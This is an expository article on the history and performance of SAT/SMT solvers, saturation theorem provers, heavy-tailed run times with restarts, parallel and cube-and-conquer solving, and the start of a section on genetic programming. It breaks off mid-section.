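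No single SMT solver is best on every kind of problem. On bit-vector problems in the 2025 SMT competition, with 20 minutes allowed per problem, cvc5 solved 952 of 1,040 and Bitwuzla solved 839, according to SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025). A third solver, YicesQS, did best when the limit was 24 seconds, so the ranking also depended on the time allowed. When the problems also involved arrays and undefined functions, Bitwuzla solved 528 of 761 and cvc5 solved 214, according to SMT-COMP's *AUFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025).

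### Industrial use

The electronics industry was an early user of SAT solvers. GRASP's circuit formulas came from chip testing, where a satisfying assignment is a set of inputs that would reveal a particular manufacturing fault.

SAT solvers are also important in bounded model checking, which looks for design errors that show up within a fixed number of steps. The program creates a variable for each bit of the system's state at each step. Some clauses describe how one state leads to the next, and others require that an error has occurred. A satisfying assignment is a step-by-step record of the error. If none exists, the design has no such error within that number of steps, although one could still occur later. A system with 1,000 bits of state, followed for 20 steps, needs 21,000 variables for its states alone.

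*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that CDCL solvers handled early problems with tens of thousands of variables and clauses up to 100 times faster than any other approach. In 2009 the main conference on computer-aided verification gave the creators of GRASP and Chaff an award for their work on CDCL solvers.

The formulas people submit to the competitions give some idea of how widely solvers have been used since then. For 2020, Froleyks and colleagues received 1,260 new formulas from 27 contributors. Of these, 393 were bit-vector problems and 106 came from cryptography. Others dealt with timetables, circuit equivalence and assigning broadcasting stations to channels. Froleyks and colleagues estimate that solvers now have thousands of applications.

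Codel and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services values research on parallel and cloud solvers and plans to support competitions for both SAT and SMT. The company provides the computers for the parallel track. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* specifies a machine with 256 GB of memory for each solver, about 500 times the memory each solver could use in the Time Leap Challenge.

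## Saturation theorem provers, from the Logic Theorist to Vampire

The first theorem-proving programs, like SAT solvers, worked on logic whose variables are either true or false. Two of them took opposite approaches to proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic.

### Imitating people or following a procedure

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to model how people look for proofs. It had a few methods, such as substituting into an axiom or working backwards from the goal, and it could reuse each theorem it proved. To prove "(P implies not P) implies not P", it started from the axiom "(A or A) implies A" and replaced A with "not P". This gave "(not P or not P) implies not P". *Principia Mathematica* defines "P implies Q" as "not P or Q", so the program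 could complete the proof by rewriting "not P or not P" as "P implies not P".

The logician Hao Wang did not try to imitate people. His procedure looks for a way to make a statement false. For "(P implies not P) implies not P" to be false, "P implies not P" would have to be true and "not P" false, so P would be true. But "P implies not P" is true only if P is false or "not P" is true, and the procedure has already ruled out both. Since nothing can make the statement false, it is a theorem. Each step removes one "and", "or", "not" or "implies", so the procedure always finishes.

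In 1960 Wang reported that an IBM 704 had proved all of the theorems of propositional logic in Principia Mathematica, more than 200, in under three minutes of computing. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 in 1957. The programs ran on different computers, so their speeds are hard to compare. Wang's more basic advantage was that his procedure will prove any theorem of propositional logic given enough time, whereas the Logic Theorist could run out of steps to try before finding a proof.

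*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) describes how Shrager got the Logic Theorist running again by transcribing a 1963 version of its code and writing an interpreter for IPL-V, the extinct language it was written in. With a limit of 20,000 machine cycles per theorem, the program proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds on a laptop. Shrager estimates that the original computer would have needed hours. One of the seven theorems it failed to prove was "not (P and not P)", which Wang's procedure proves in three steps.

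This run is weak evidence about the value of extra computing power, because its limit counts steps instead of seconds. A faster computer would reach the limit sooner, with the same 16 proofs. A useful test would raise the limit to, say, 20 million cycles and count the proofs again, but Shrager gives results for only one limit. Even with a higher limit, the program's other limits of 50 subproblems and 50 substitutions per theorem could stop it first. The 20,000-cycle limit only prevents the program from starting new subproblems. The whole run took about 574,000 cycles, more than 23 times 20,000, so some attempts probably ran well past the limit.

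### Resolution and unification

Most of mathematics needs first-order logic, which can express statements about every object of some kind. No procedure can determine, for every such statement, whether it has a proof. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

Most modern provers build on resolution, which J. Alan Robinson published in 1965. Here is a small problem in the form of clauses, where x, y and z can be anyone:

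1. not Parent(x, y) or Ancestor(x, y)
2. not Parent(x, y) or not Ancestor(y, z) or Ancestor(x, z)
3. Parent(Ann, Bob)
4. Parent(Bob, Cal)
5. not Ancestor(Ann, Cal)

The first clause means that every parent is an ancestor, and the second that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. To prove that Ann is an ancestor of Cal, the prover adds the opposite as clause 5 and looks for a contradiction.

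Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, cancels that pair and joins whatever is left. The two statements must first match, and unification finds values for the variables that make them identical. For example, "Ancestor(x, z)" in clause 2 matches "Ancestor(Ann, Cal)" in clause 5 if x is Ann and z is Cal. The proof takes four steps:

| New clause | Derived from | Values |
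|---|---|---|
| 6. not Parent(Ann, y) or not Ancestor(y, Cal) | 5 and 2 | x = Ann, z = Cal |
| 7. not Ancestor(Bob, Cal) | 6 and 3 | y = Bob |
| 8. not Parent(Bob, Cal) | 7 and 1 | x = Bob, y = Cal |
| 9. (empty: contradiction) | 8 and 4 | none needed |

Unification sets only the variables it has to. It leaves y unset in clause 6, so this one clause covers everybody who might come between Ann and Cal. A program that filled in names first would need a separate clause for each person.

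A saturation prover keeps deriving clauses in this way until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows. It may never run out of new clauses. Combining clause 2 with itself gives a rule about grandparents, combining that with clause 2 gives one about great-grandparents, and so on. The prover therefore has to choose inferences fairly, so that it eventually makes every one that could matter. *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover*, a 2017 account of testing Vampire, points out that no finite test can expose a violation of this requirement, because a prover that has delayed an inference for an hour may still make it later.

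### The given-clause loop

William McCune wrote the prover Otter at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and released it in 1988. Andrei Voronkov completed the first version of Vampire in 1993, and Stephan Schulz wrote another leading prover, E. All three organise their work around two sets of clauses. The active set holds clauses that the prover has already combined with one another, and the passive set holds those still waiting. The prover repeats these steps:

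1. **Selection.** It picks one clause from the passive set, called the given clause.
2. **Simplification.** It uses known facts to shorten the given clause, and drops it if it adds nothing.
3. **Inference.** It moves the given clause to the active set and derives everything that follows from combining it with the clauses there.
4. **Deletion.** It simplifies the new clauses, throws away the redundant ones and puts the rest in the passive set.

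A clause is redundant if the prover already has something at least as strong. If it has the clause "not Parent(x, Ann)", which means that nobody is Ann's parent, it can delete "not Parent(Bob, Ann) or Ancestor(Cal, Ann)". Deletion can remove nearly all the clauses a prover generates. In one long search from 1992, Otter generated 6.7 million clauses and kept about 20,000.

The choice of the given clause matters most, and nobody knows a reliable way to tell whether a clause will be part of a proof. Provers usually choose light clauses, those with few symbols, because they take little computation to process and are often more general. They also choose the oldest clause from time to time, so that every clause is eventually chosen. In one common setting, Vampire chooses one clause by age for every five by weight.

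A finished proof is much easier to judge, because a checker only has to confirm each step. In *Case Study* (2025), Vampire proved over 7,800 problems, and an independent checker accepted every one of its detailed proofs. Half of the proofs took 0.006 seconds or less to check, but the largest took 43 minutes.

### Superposition for equality

Equations are especially difficult for a prover because it can use them in either direction. Given x + 0 = x, it can shorten a formula by replacing x + 0 with x, but it can also expand x into x + 0, then (x + 0) + 0, and so on without end.

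Superposition deals with this by ranking all expressions from simple to complex. Broadly, it uses an equation only to replace the more complex side with the simpler one. It also looks for places where two equations overlap. Suppose a prover knows that

mother(mother(x)) = grandmother(x).

The expression mother(mother(mother(x))) contains the left side twice. Replacing the outer pair gives grandmother(mother(x)), while replacing the inner pair gives mother(grandmother(x)). The two results must be equal, so the prover adds

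grandmother(mother(x)) = mother(grandmother(x)).

The prover finds this new fact by unifying part of one equation with the left side of another, without trying arbitrary substitutions. The ranking affects both which inferences it makes and which clauses it can remove by simplification, so a different ranking can lead to a very different search.

### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

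n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". Robbins could not prove it, and the problem later defeated the logician Alfred Tarski and his students. In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C).

McCune's program EQP proved in October 1996 that such elements always exist. The successful search took about eight days on a single workstation processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. Otter then produced a version of the proof that a separate program could check.

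McCune chose the settings. EQP discarded every equation with more than 70 symbols, which kept the search small but removed any guarantee of finding a proof. It also restricted unification. Hurd (2004) explains in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* that two sums of n terms can match in as many as n! ways when order and grouping make no difference. With eight terms, one attempted match can produce up to 40,320 results, and EQP used a rule of thumb to keep only some of them.

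*Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune as writing that the solution was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran many searches, studying the output and adjusting the settings between runs, and several succeeded. The eight days therefore exclude the earlier runs and the human judgment that went into them. Otter also proved a difficult theorem in group theory after several lengthy searches, and McCune's *A Case Study in Automated Theorem Proving* attributes much of the success to the way the problem was written and the choice of search strategy.

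### What longer runs added

The largest test of how much a prover gains from extra time used problems from the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao proposed in 2024. Its participants took 4,694 equations about a single operation and tried to determine, for every pair, whether the first implies the second. For example, x * y = y * x does not imply (x * y) * z = x * (y * z), because taking the average of two numbers satisfies the first equation but not the second.

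In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) ran Vampire on all 22 million questions. Vampire alternated between saturation, which is good at proving implications, and a model builder, which uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL to look for finite counterexamples. Each run covered only the questions that earlier runs had left open.

| Run, in order | Implications proved | Implications refuted |
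|---|---|---|
| Model builder, short limit | 275,209 | 13,837,151 |
| Saturation, short limit | 7,895,986 | 778 |
| Model builder, 60 seconds | 0 | 16,302 |
| Saturation, 600 seconds | 2,390 | 36 |
| Model builder, 600 seconds | 0 | 28 |

The short limit was 500 million processor instructions, or about a fifth of a second at the speed reported in *Case Study*. The long saturation run was allowed roughly 3,000 times as long and added only 0.03% to the number of proofs, because only 2,390 true implications were left to prove. It proved all of them. Since most of the problems were easy, this result cannot show how much a prover would gain from more time on hard ones.

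The model builder's results are better evidence of diminishing returns. After the last run, 1,062 questions remained open. All are false implications, and only 310 need an infinite counterexample, so about 780 had a finite one when the run began. The run found just 28 of these, despite having ten times as much time. Counterexamples quickly become harder to find as they get larger. An operation on two elements has 16 possible tables, one on three elements has 19,683, and one on four has about 4.3 billion. The SAT solver doesn't check the tables one by one, but its search still gets harder as their number grows.

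More processors shortened searches that one processor could already finish. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) reports results for a problem in propositional logic, which asks for a proof from one axiom that implications can be chained together. Otter took about 11 hours in 1990 and 8 hours in 1992. ROO, a parallel version of Otter, took 21 minutes with 24 processes, a speedup of about 23. In other tests from 1992, Otter took between two and four hours, depending on its strategy. Recent versions of E and Vampire failed to solve the problem, according to the records of the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), the standard collection for testing provers. Those tests probably allowed far less time than Otter's original runs, so the newer provers may have failed because they ran out of time, used a poor strategy or both.

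### Old provers and the annual competition

Nobody seems to have repeated the Time Leap Challenge for theorem provers by running old and new programs on both old and new computers. The nearest substitute is the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), a contest for fully automatic provers. Every year its organisers enter a 2009 version of Prover9, McCune's successor to Otter, as a fixed point of comparison.

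In TPTP's published results for 2025, Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of 500 first-order theorems, E solved 364 and the old Prover9 solved 119, all on the same type of computer. Prover9 used a single processor core, while Vampire could use several, but that explains only part of the gap. Vampire solved 183 of the problems without using more than one core's worth of computation, still more than Prover9's total. The previous version of Vampire solved 466, more than the newest one.

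Results from different years are harder to compare. Prover9 solved 127 of 500 problems in TPTP's results for 2023, eight more than in 2025, but the problems were different. In TPTP's results for 2002, Vampire solved 158 of 175 problems and Otter solved 60, in a division for problems already in clause form. Vampire solved about 90% of its problems in both 2002 and 2025, but it may still have improved, because the selection of problems depends on what current provers can solve. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, explains that the organisers choose problems that some current provers can solve and others cannot, so old problems become too easy to qualify as provers improve.

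The latest competition took place in Lisbon on July 27, 2026, with 23 systems. Vampire won every division for the second year in a row, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). A log from TPTP (2026) shows that Vampire ran on seven cores with a limit of three minutes per problem.

### Why strategy often matters more than time

Sutcliffe notes that provers solve most of their problems quickly and very few slowly. In 2025, Vampire's successful first-order proofs took 6.6 seconds on average, although the competition normally allows at least two minutes.

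The given-clause loop may explain this. In a rough model, the prover combines each given clause with all the earlier ones, so processing n clauses takes about n²/2 combinations. If it can process 10,000 clauses in the time available, doubling the time raises that to only about 14,100. If the proof depends on the 100,000th clause, the prover needs 100 times as long as it did for 10,000. A selection rule that moved the same clause up to 1,000th place would let the prover reach it in a hundredth of the time needed for 10,000. Real provers delete clauses and avoid many of the combinations, so the figures vary, but changing the order of selection can easily matter more than doubling the speed.

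A strategy can also prevent useless inferences. In the family example, clause 2 could combine with itself forever. If the prover allows resolution only on the clause's first part, "not Parent(x, y)", the clause can combine only with facts about parents. This prevents the endless series of rules, and the prover still finds the proof.

*Selecting the Selection* (2016) measured how much it matters which parts of a clause a prover resolves on. Vampire tried each problem with many different rules for making this choice, with ten seconds for each attempt. It solved 5,908 problems with at least one rule but only 1,952 with every rule, so for about two-thirds of the solved problems, success within the time limit depended on the rule.

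Good settings can make up for an older program. In *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016), Otter proved 62% of a set of geometry theorems without special guidance and 76% with a strategy that favoured clauses resembling parts of the goal. Another group had proved 37% with E, Vampire and SPASS. Neither group set out to compare programs, and the Otter users credited their choice of settings for the higher score. They eventually proved every theorem, but only by supplying intermediate results and hints.

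These rules for guiding the search are a metalevel by Cox and Raja's definition, and most began as human designs. The long-term record also suggests that faster hardware alone was not enough. Suttner, Sutcliffe and Perrault found in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) that the share of TPTP problems solved by any prover kept rising between 1997 and 2020, but more slowly after 2015, while computers continued to get faster. One burst of progress came in 2014 and 2015, when Vampire's developers enabled it to read a type of problem it could not handle before.

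No single strategy is best for every problem. In 2025 the competition included 1,000 problems from Sledgehammer, a tool that sends questions from a proof assistant to automatic provers. Vampire 5.0 solved 434 of them, and E solved 429, including 36 that no other system solved. Vampire's competition mode therefore divides its time among many strategies, and its developers now search for new ones automatically.

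## Combinatorial explosion and heavy-tailed running times

Switching between strategies, as Vampire does, cannot help with every problem. Some problems are hard for every strategy because the program's rules of inference allow no short proof. Others have a solution that the same program finds in a second on one run and fails to find for days on the next. Faster hardware helps little with either difficulty, but changing the method can remove it.

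### When every proof is long

By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To encode this for a SAT solver, a programmer creates one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to be in at least one hole, and the rest forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is small by modern standards. No assignment satisfies the formula, and the solver has to prove this.

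Every clause that a CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution, the same rule that saturation provers use. The learned clauses therefore amount to a resolution proof, so the solver needs at least as many steps as the shortest such proof. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that even the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives the bound as 2^Ω(n), meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0 once n is large. The obvious proof takes about 2^n steps, multiplied by a much smaller factor, and according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, Haken's result leaves little room to improve on it.

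Suppose the work doubles with each extra pigeon. A computer 1,000 times as fast can then handle about ten more pigeons in the same time (log 1,000 / log 2), and another thousandfold speedup adds ten more. Haken's theorem does not give the exact rate, but even if each pigeon added only 10% to the work, each thousandfold speedup would still add a constant 72 pigeons. The depth of a chess search grows with computing speed in the same way, but alpha-beta could lower the branching factor in chess, while no choice of variables can make a resolution proof shorter than Haken's bound.

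A stronger proof system can. Extended resolution has one additional rule, which lets a proof define a new variable as shorthand for a combination of existing ones. Suppose somebody had fitted n + 1 pigeons into n holes. Take away the last pigeon and close the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the place the last pigeon has just left. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons into one hole, which is impossible. The new variables record where each pigeon is after a round of moves:

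new(i, j) = old(i, j) or (old(i, n) and old(n + 1, j)).

That is, pigeon i is now in hole j if it was there before, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. Each round takes roughly n³ resolution steps and there are about n rounds, so the proof has roughly n⁴ steps. For 50 holes, n⁴ is about six million, while 2^n is about 10^15. With n⁴ steps, a thousandfold speedup multiplies the number of pigeons that can be handled in the same time by 5.6, whereas with 2^n steps it adds only ten.

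Proof checkers can already handle such arguments. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, explain that DRAT, a standard format for SAT proofs, is essentially as powerful as extended resolution. Finding useful definitions is the hard part, because ordinary clause learning uses only variables already in the formula.

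Not every stronger system helps. Resolution over parities extends resolution to reason about whether an odd or even number of statements are true. Braun (2026) proved in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution*, with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, that this system still needs exponentially long proofs for a version of the pigeonhole principle that writes each pigeon's hole number in binary. The bound starts at about 4.3 billion holes, where a proof needs more than 10^55 lines, so it shows how the difficulty grows but doesn't apply to formulas of practical size.

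### The same problem, run 10,000 times

A solver sometimes gets stuck on a formula that it could solve in a moment, and long proofs cannot explain why. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) investigated this in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* by adding a little randomness to existing solvers. When several variables looked about equally good to try next, the solver picked one at random. They then ran it up to 10,000 times on a single problem, changing only the random numbers, and counted how often it backtracked.

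In one problem, the program had to complete a partly filled 11 × 11 grid so that each of 11 symbols appeared once in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The average run length never stabilized, however many runs were included, because occasionally a new run was long enough to shift it. On a school timetable problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

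For large t, the chance that a run takes longer than t roughly followed a power law:

P(T > t) ~ C t^(−a).

Here C is a constant, and very long runs are more common when a is smaller. The variance is infinite if a is below 2, and the mean is also infinite if a is 1 or less. For example, suppose a = 1 and one run in 10 lasts more than 10 seconds, one in 100 more than 100 seconds, and so on. Runs of 10 to 100 seconds add about 2.3 seconds to the average. Runs of 100 to 1,000 seconds are a tenth as common but ten times as long, so they add another 2.3 seconds. Every later range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. A real search has a maximum length, so its true average is finite, but Gomes and colleagues note that runs on realistic problems rarely reach that maximum.

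All their estimates of a were below 1. The last column below shows what the power law implies for a computer 1,000 times as fast with the same time limit.

| Problem | Estimate of a | Unfinished runs with 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 0.10 | divided by 2 |
| School timetable | 0.22 | divided by 4.5 |
| Delivery planning, Satz solver | 0.36 | divided by 12 |
| Delivery planning, Relsat solver | 0.67 | divided by 100 |

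The timetable measurements fit this calculation fairly well, since a thousandfold increase in backtracks cut the unfinished share from 20% to 5%. Relsat's tail may have been lighter than Satz's because Relsat learned some clauses from its conflicts and Satz did not.

Gomes and colleagues suggested that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. If the program sets these well at the start, it can easily set the others. If it makes a bad choice early on, it may try an exponential number of settings for variables that do not matter before it returns to the mistake. Consistent with this, they found no heavy tails on problems without a solution, where the program has to rule out every possibility regardless of its early choices.

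### Restarts

The remedy is to give up quickly and try again. Suppose a run ends in 1 second with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 10,000 seconds. Its average length is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,000 ≈ 9,000 seconds,

or two and a half hours. Now stop every run after one second and restart it with new random numbers. On average the program fails nine times before it succeeds, so it needs 10 seconds in total. Without restarts, it would take a computer 900 times as fast to match that average. The long tail disappears too, because the chance of failing for a whole minute is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%.

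How much restarting helps depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of half a second the program would never finish, and with one of 100 seconds it would take an average of about 900 seconds. In the delivery-planning problem, Gomes and colleagues needed an average of 1,861 backtracks when Satz restarted after every 16, but about 148,000 when it restarted after every 4 and 13,000 when it restarted after every 250. With a good cutoff, the average time fell from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. A circuit-design problem that Satz had failed to solve in 24 hours took 165 seconds. A block-stacking problem, which showed no sign of a heavy tail, improved only from 30 minutes to 23. These times exclude the work of finding a good cutoff, which for the hardest problems meant trial and error.

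Michael Luby and colleagues devised a schedule for when nobody knows the right cutoff. In units of some short time, the runs last

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

Whenever the program has completed two runs of the same length, it does one twice as long. In the first 15 runs it spends eight units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, so it never spends much more time on one length than on another. With a unit of one second, this schedule solves the example above in about 17 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the best cutoff. The longest run also keeps growing, so the program will eventually finish a problem that has no quick solution. In practice, Gomes and colleagues often found the schedule too slow to reach a useful length.

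According to *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024), Chaff was the first CDCL solver to restart. Its successors restart only partly because of heavy tails, since restarts are also standard on formulas with no solution. A CDCL solver keeps its learned clauses and activity scores when it restarts, so it loses little work. It made its earliest choices when it had the least information about the formula, and a restart lets it branch first on variables from recent conflicts instead. CaDiCaL also periodically resets the record of which value to try first for each variable.

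### Portfolios and the number of processors

A program can also run its attempts in parallel. In a parallel portfolio, several solvers, or differently configured copies of one solver, work on the same problem, and the first to finish supplies the answer. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a run takes either 1 second or 10,000 seconds.

| Processors | Average without restarts | Speedup | Average with restarts every second | Speedup |
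|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 s | 1 | 10 s | 1 |
| 10 | 3,487 s | 2.6 | 1.5 s | 6.5 |
| 50 | 53 s | 171 | 1.01 s | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1.3 s | 7,100 | 1.00 s | 10 |

Without restarts, 100 processors are 7,100 times as fast as one, because at least one of them almost certainly gets a short run. But a single processor can get most of that gain by restarting. 100 processors are only ten times as fast as one that restarts, because no run can take less than a second. A speedup larger than the number of processors can therefore be a sign that the single-processor program was inefficient.

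Real parallel solvers also exchange learned clauses, which are valid for every copy. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes tests of one such solver on up to 2,048 cores. In some tests, a few very large speedups pulled the mean above the number of cores, while the median stayed below it. The review also reports one group's conclusion that solvers cannot produce some proofs in a highly parallel way. More processors cannot shorten a sequence of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

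Schreiber and Sanders (2022), in *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud*, likewise observed that earlier large-scale solvers used many processors inefficiently on most formulas. They developed Mallob, a system that can add processors to a problem or take them away while the solver is running. Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) put the speedup of the best clause-sharing systems on challenging problems in the hundreds. The 2026 SAT competition, as reported by SAtRes, gives a less flattering picture of the whole range of formulas:

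| Track | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds per formula | Solved by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

Mallob's solver produced the last two results. With 25 times as many cores, it solved about the same number of formulas in a fifth of the time. This is only a rough measure of the benefit, because the 32-core version probably solved most of its formulas well before the time limit. The single-core winner was a different program, so the first row is harder to compare.

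*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes running many copies of Kissat that differ only in simple random ways, along with a few local search programs. This replaces the Mallob team's earlier, elaborate mix of settings. Several preprocessors run in parallel with these programs, and when one simplifies the formula, the cores gradually switch to the simpler version.

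When there are many problems to solve, giving each one a few cores is often more efficient. Schreiber (2025), in *Distributed Incremental SAT Solving with Mallob*, ran 587 planning problems at once on 2,348 cores, four per problem. The speedups were significant in areas where the planner spent most of its time on SAT solving.

### Cube-and-conquer

Cube-and-conquer divides a problem into cases, whereas a portfolio sets every processor to work on the whole problem. A cube is a list of assumptions that defines one case, and the cubes together must cover every possibility. For example, a program could split a formula into the cases "A", "not A and B" and "not A and not B". If every case leads to a contradiction, the formula has no solution. Separate CDCL solvers can work on the cases without communicating.

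The program chooses where to split by looking ahead. It sets a variable to true, works out the consequences and measures how much simpler the formula becomes, then does the same for false. It usually picks the variable with the highest product of the two scores, which favours splits that make both halves easier. This takes far more computation than updating activity scores, but it is needed only near the top of the tree. CDCL then solves the remaining subproblems, which it does much faster than lookahead would.

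Heule and colleagues used this method to settle a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. Is it possible to divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5? The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided in this way, but those up to 7,825 cannot. In every successful division up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since

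5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

there is no group left for 7,825.

The Schur number problem has the same form. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) examines the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. The limit is 160, compared with 4 for two colours. With a simple restriction on the first few numbers, a solver can find a colouring up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that no colouring reaches 161 took more than 14 CPU years, where a CPU year is one processor core working for a year.

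A third case comes from geometry. An empty hexagon is a set of six points that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. In *Happy Ending*, Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved that any 30 points contain one if no three lie on a line. A set of 29 points without one was already known.

| Result | Computing time | Elapsed time or machines | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 35,000 CPU hours (4 years) | 2 days on 800 cores | almost 200 TB |
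| Schur number five | just over 14 CPU years | under 3 days with 2,400 solver copies | 2.18 PB, compressed |
| Empty hexagon | 17,300 CPU hours (2 years) | 1,000 two-core machines | 180 TB |

Checking proofs of this size is also a large computation. For Schur number five, converting the proof for a formally verified checker and then checking it took 36 CPU years, over twice as long as finding it. For the empty hexagon, the checker read each proof while the solver was still writing it, so nobody had to store the 180 terabytes. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) also reports saving storage, by checking each proof, recording a short digital fingerprint of it and then deleting the proof.

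Proofs of impossibility are worth the computation they require because a failed search can be misleading. In a variant called the weak Schur number, a and b must be different. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that the limit for five colours was 196, but *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley whose title gives the limit as more than 200.

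### What a good split is worth

Dividing a problem into independent cases lets the program use thousands of processors with little waste, but a poor division can create more work than it saves. Heule and colleagues compared several splitting rules on five randomly chosen pieces of the Pythagorean problem. CDCL alone took 2,641 seconds in total. Splitting by the simplest rule, which counts how many variables each choice settles, took 4,149 seconds. A rule they had tuned by hand for this problem took 908 seconds. For the whole problem, they estimated that the standard rule would need 300,000 CPU hours, almost nine times as long as the tuned one.

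The number of pieces also affects the total running time. Heule split one part of the Schur problem into different numbers of cases and solved them all on a single core. With only a few cases, the total time was longer than with no split, because some cases were about as hard as the original. The total was far lower with around 10,000 cases, but it rose again with many more because the splitting itself took so much time.

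Heule and Scheucher first estimated that the empty hexagon problem would take 1,000 CPU years with a straightforward formula and a standard splitting tool. They reduced this to about two CPU years by rewriting the formula and designing the split by hand. Computer speed would have to double nine times to produce the same gain. On one randomly chosen piece, rewriting the formula cut the solving time from 243 seconds to 39, so most of the improvement probably came from the split. They also reduced the solver's restarts, which improved its performance on these formulas.

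They tested the split separately on an easier problem about 24 points, which they expected to take about 1,000 CPU hours without splitting. Their best split, into 7,393 cases, took 231 CPU hours, while the standard tool's split into 8,192 cases would have taken about 10,000. Thousands of processors would have finished either set of cases much sooner than one, but most of the computing time for the standard split would have gone to extra work that the split created.

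Choosing splits is metalevel reasoning, and it used 62% of the computing time for the Pythagorean triples problem. It clearly saved more time than it took, although its success depended on rules that people had adapted to each problem. Such adaptation may not always be necessary. In *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025), which applies cube-and-conquer to a different mathematical conjecture, two general-purpose splitting tools were effective without a hand-made split.

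## Genetic programming and its human-competitive results

Genetic programming searches for whole programs instead of moves, assignments or proofs. It creates a population of random programs, tests them, and breeds new ones from the better ones. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, the computer scientist John Koza (2010) listed 76 results of this method that matched human work by some stated standard. He also claimed that five roughly tenfold increases in computing power had each led to more substantial results.

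### How programs breed

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. For "(x × x) + 1", the top of the tree is "+", with "×" and 1 below it and two copies of x below the "×". Branches can move from one tree to another without breaking the syntax. Every function must accept any value a branch can produce, so designers adapt functions that could fail. Langdon (2023), in *Jaws 30*, gives the example of a "protected" logarithm, which returns a set value when its input is zero or negative instead of stopping the program.

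Suppose the goal is a formula that gives 1, 3, 7 and 13 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. These four inputs, with their correct answers, are the fitness cases. A program's fitness here is its total error, and lower is better. Three random programs might score as follows:

| Program | Answers | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14 |
| x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 10 |
| 2 − x | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 24 |

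To select a parent, the system can pick a few programs at random and keep the one with the smallest error. This favours x × x but sometimes selects x + 1. Crossover then replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. If x × x replaces the x in x + 1, the child is (x × x) + 1, which has an error of only 6. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. If it changed the 1 in this child to 2 − x, the error would rise to 10, and the program would be less likely to be selected as a parent.

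In the next generation, crossover might replace the 1 in (x × x) + 1 with x + 1. The result, (x × x) + (x + 1), fits all four cases, so the run can stop. If no program fits them all, the run continues until it reaches a set number of generations. A program that just stored the four answers would also have an error of zero, so zero error on the fitness cases doesn't guarantee that a program is correct for other values of x.

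### The evaluation budget

The number of evaluations in a run is

population × generations × fitness cases.

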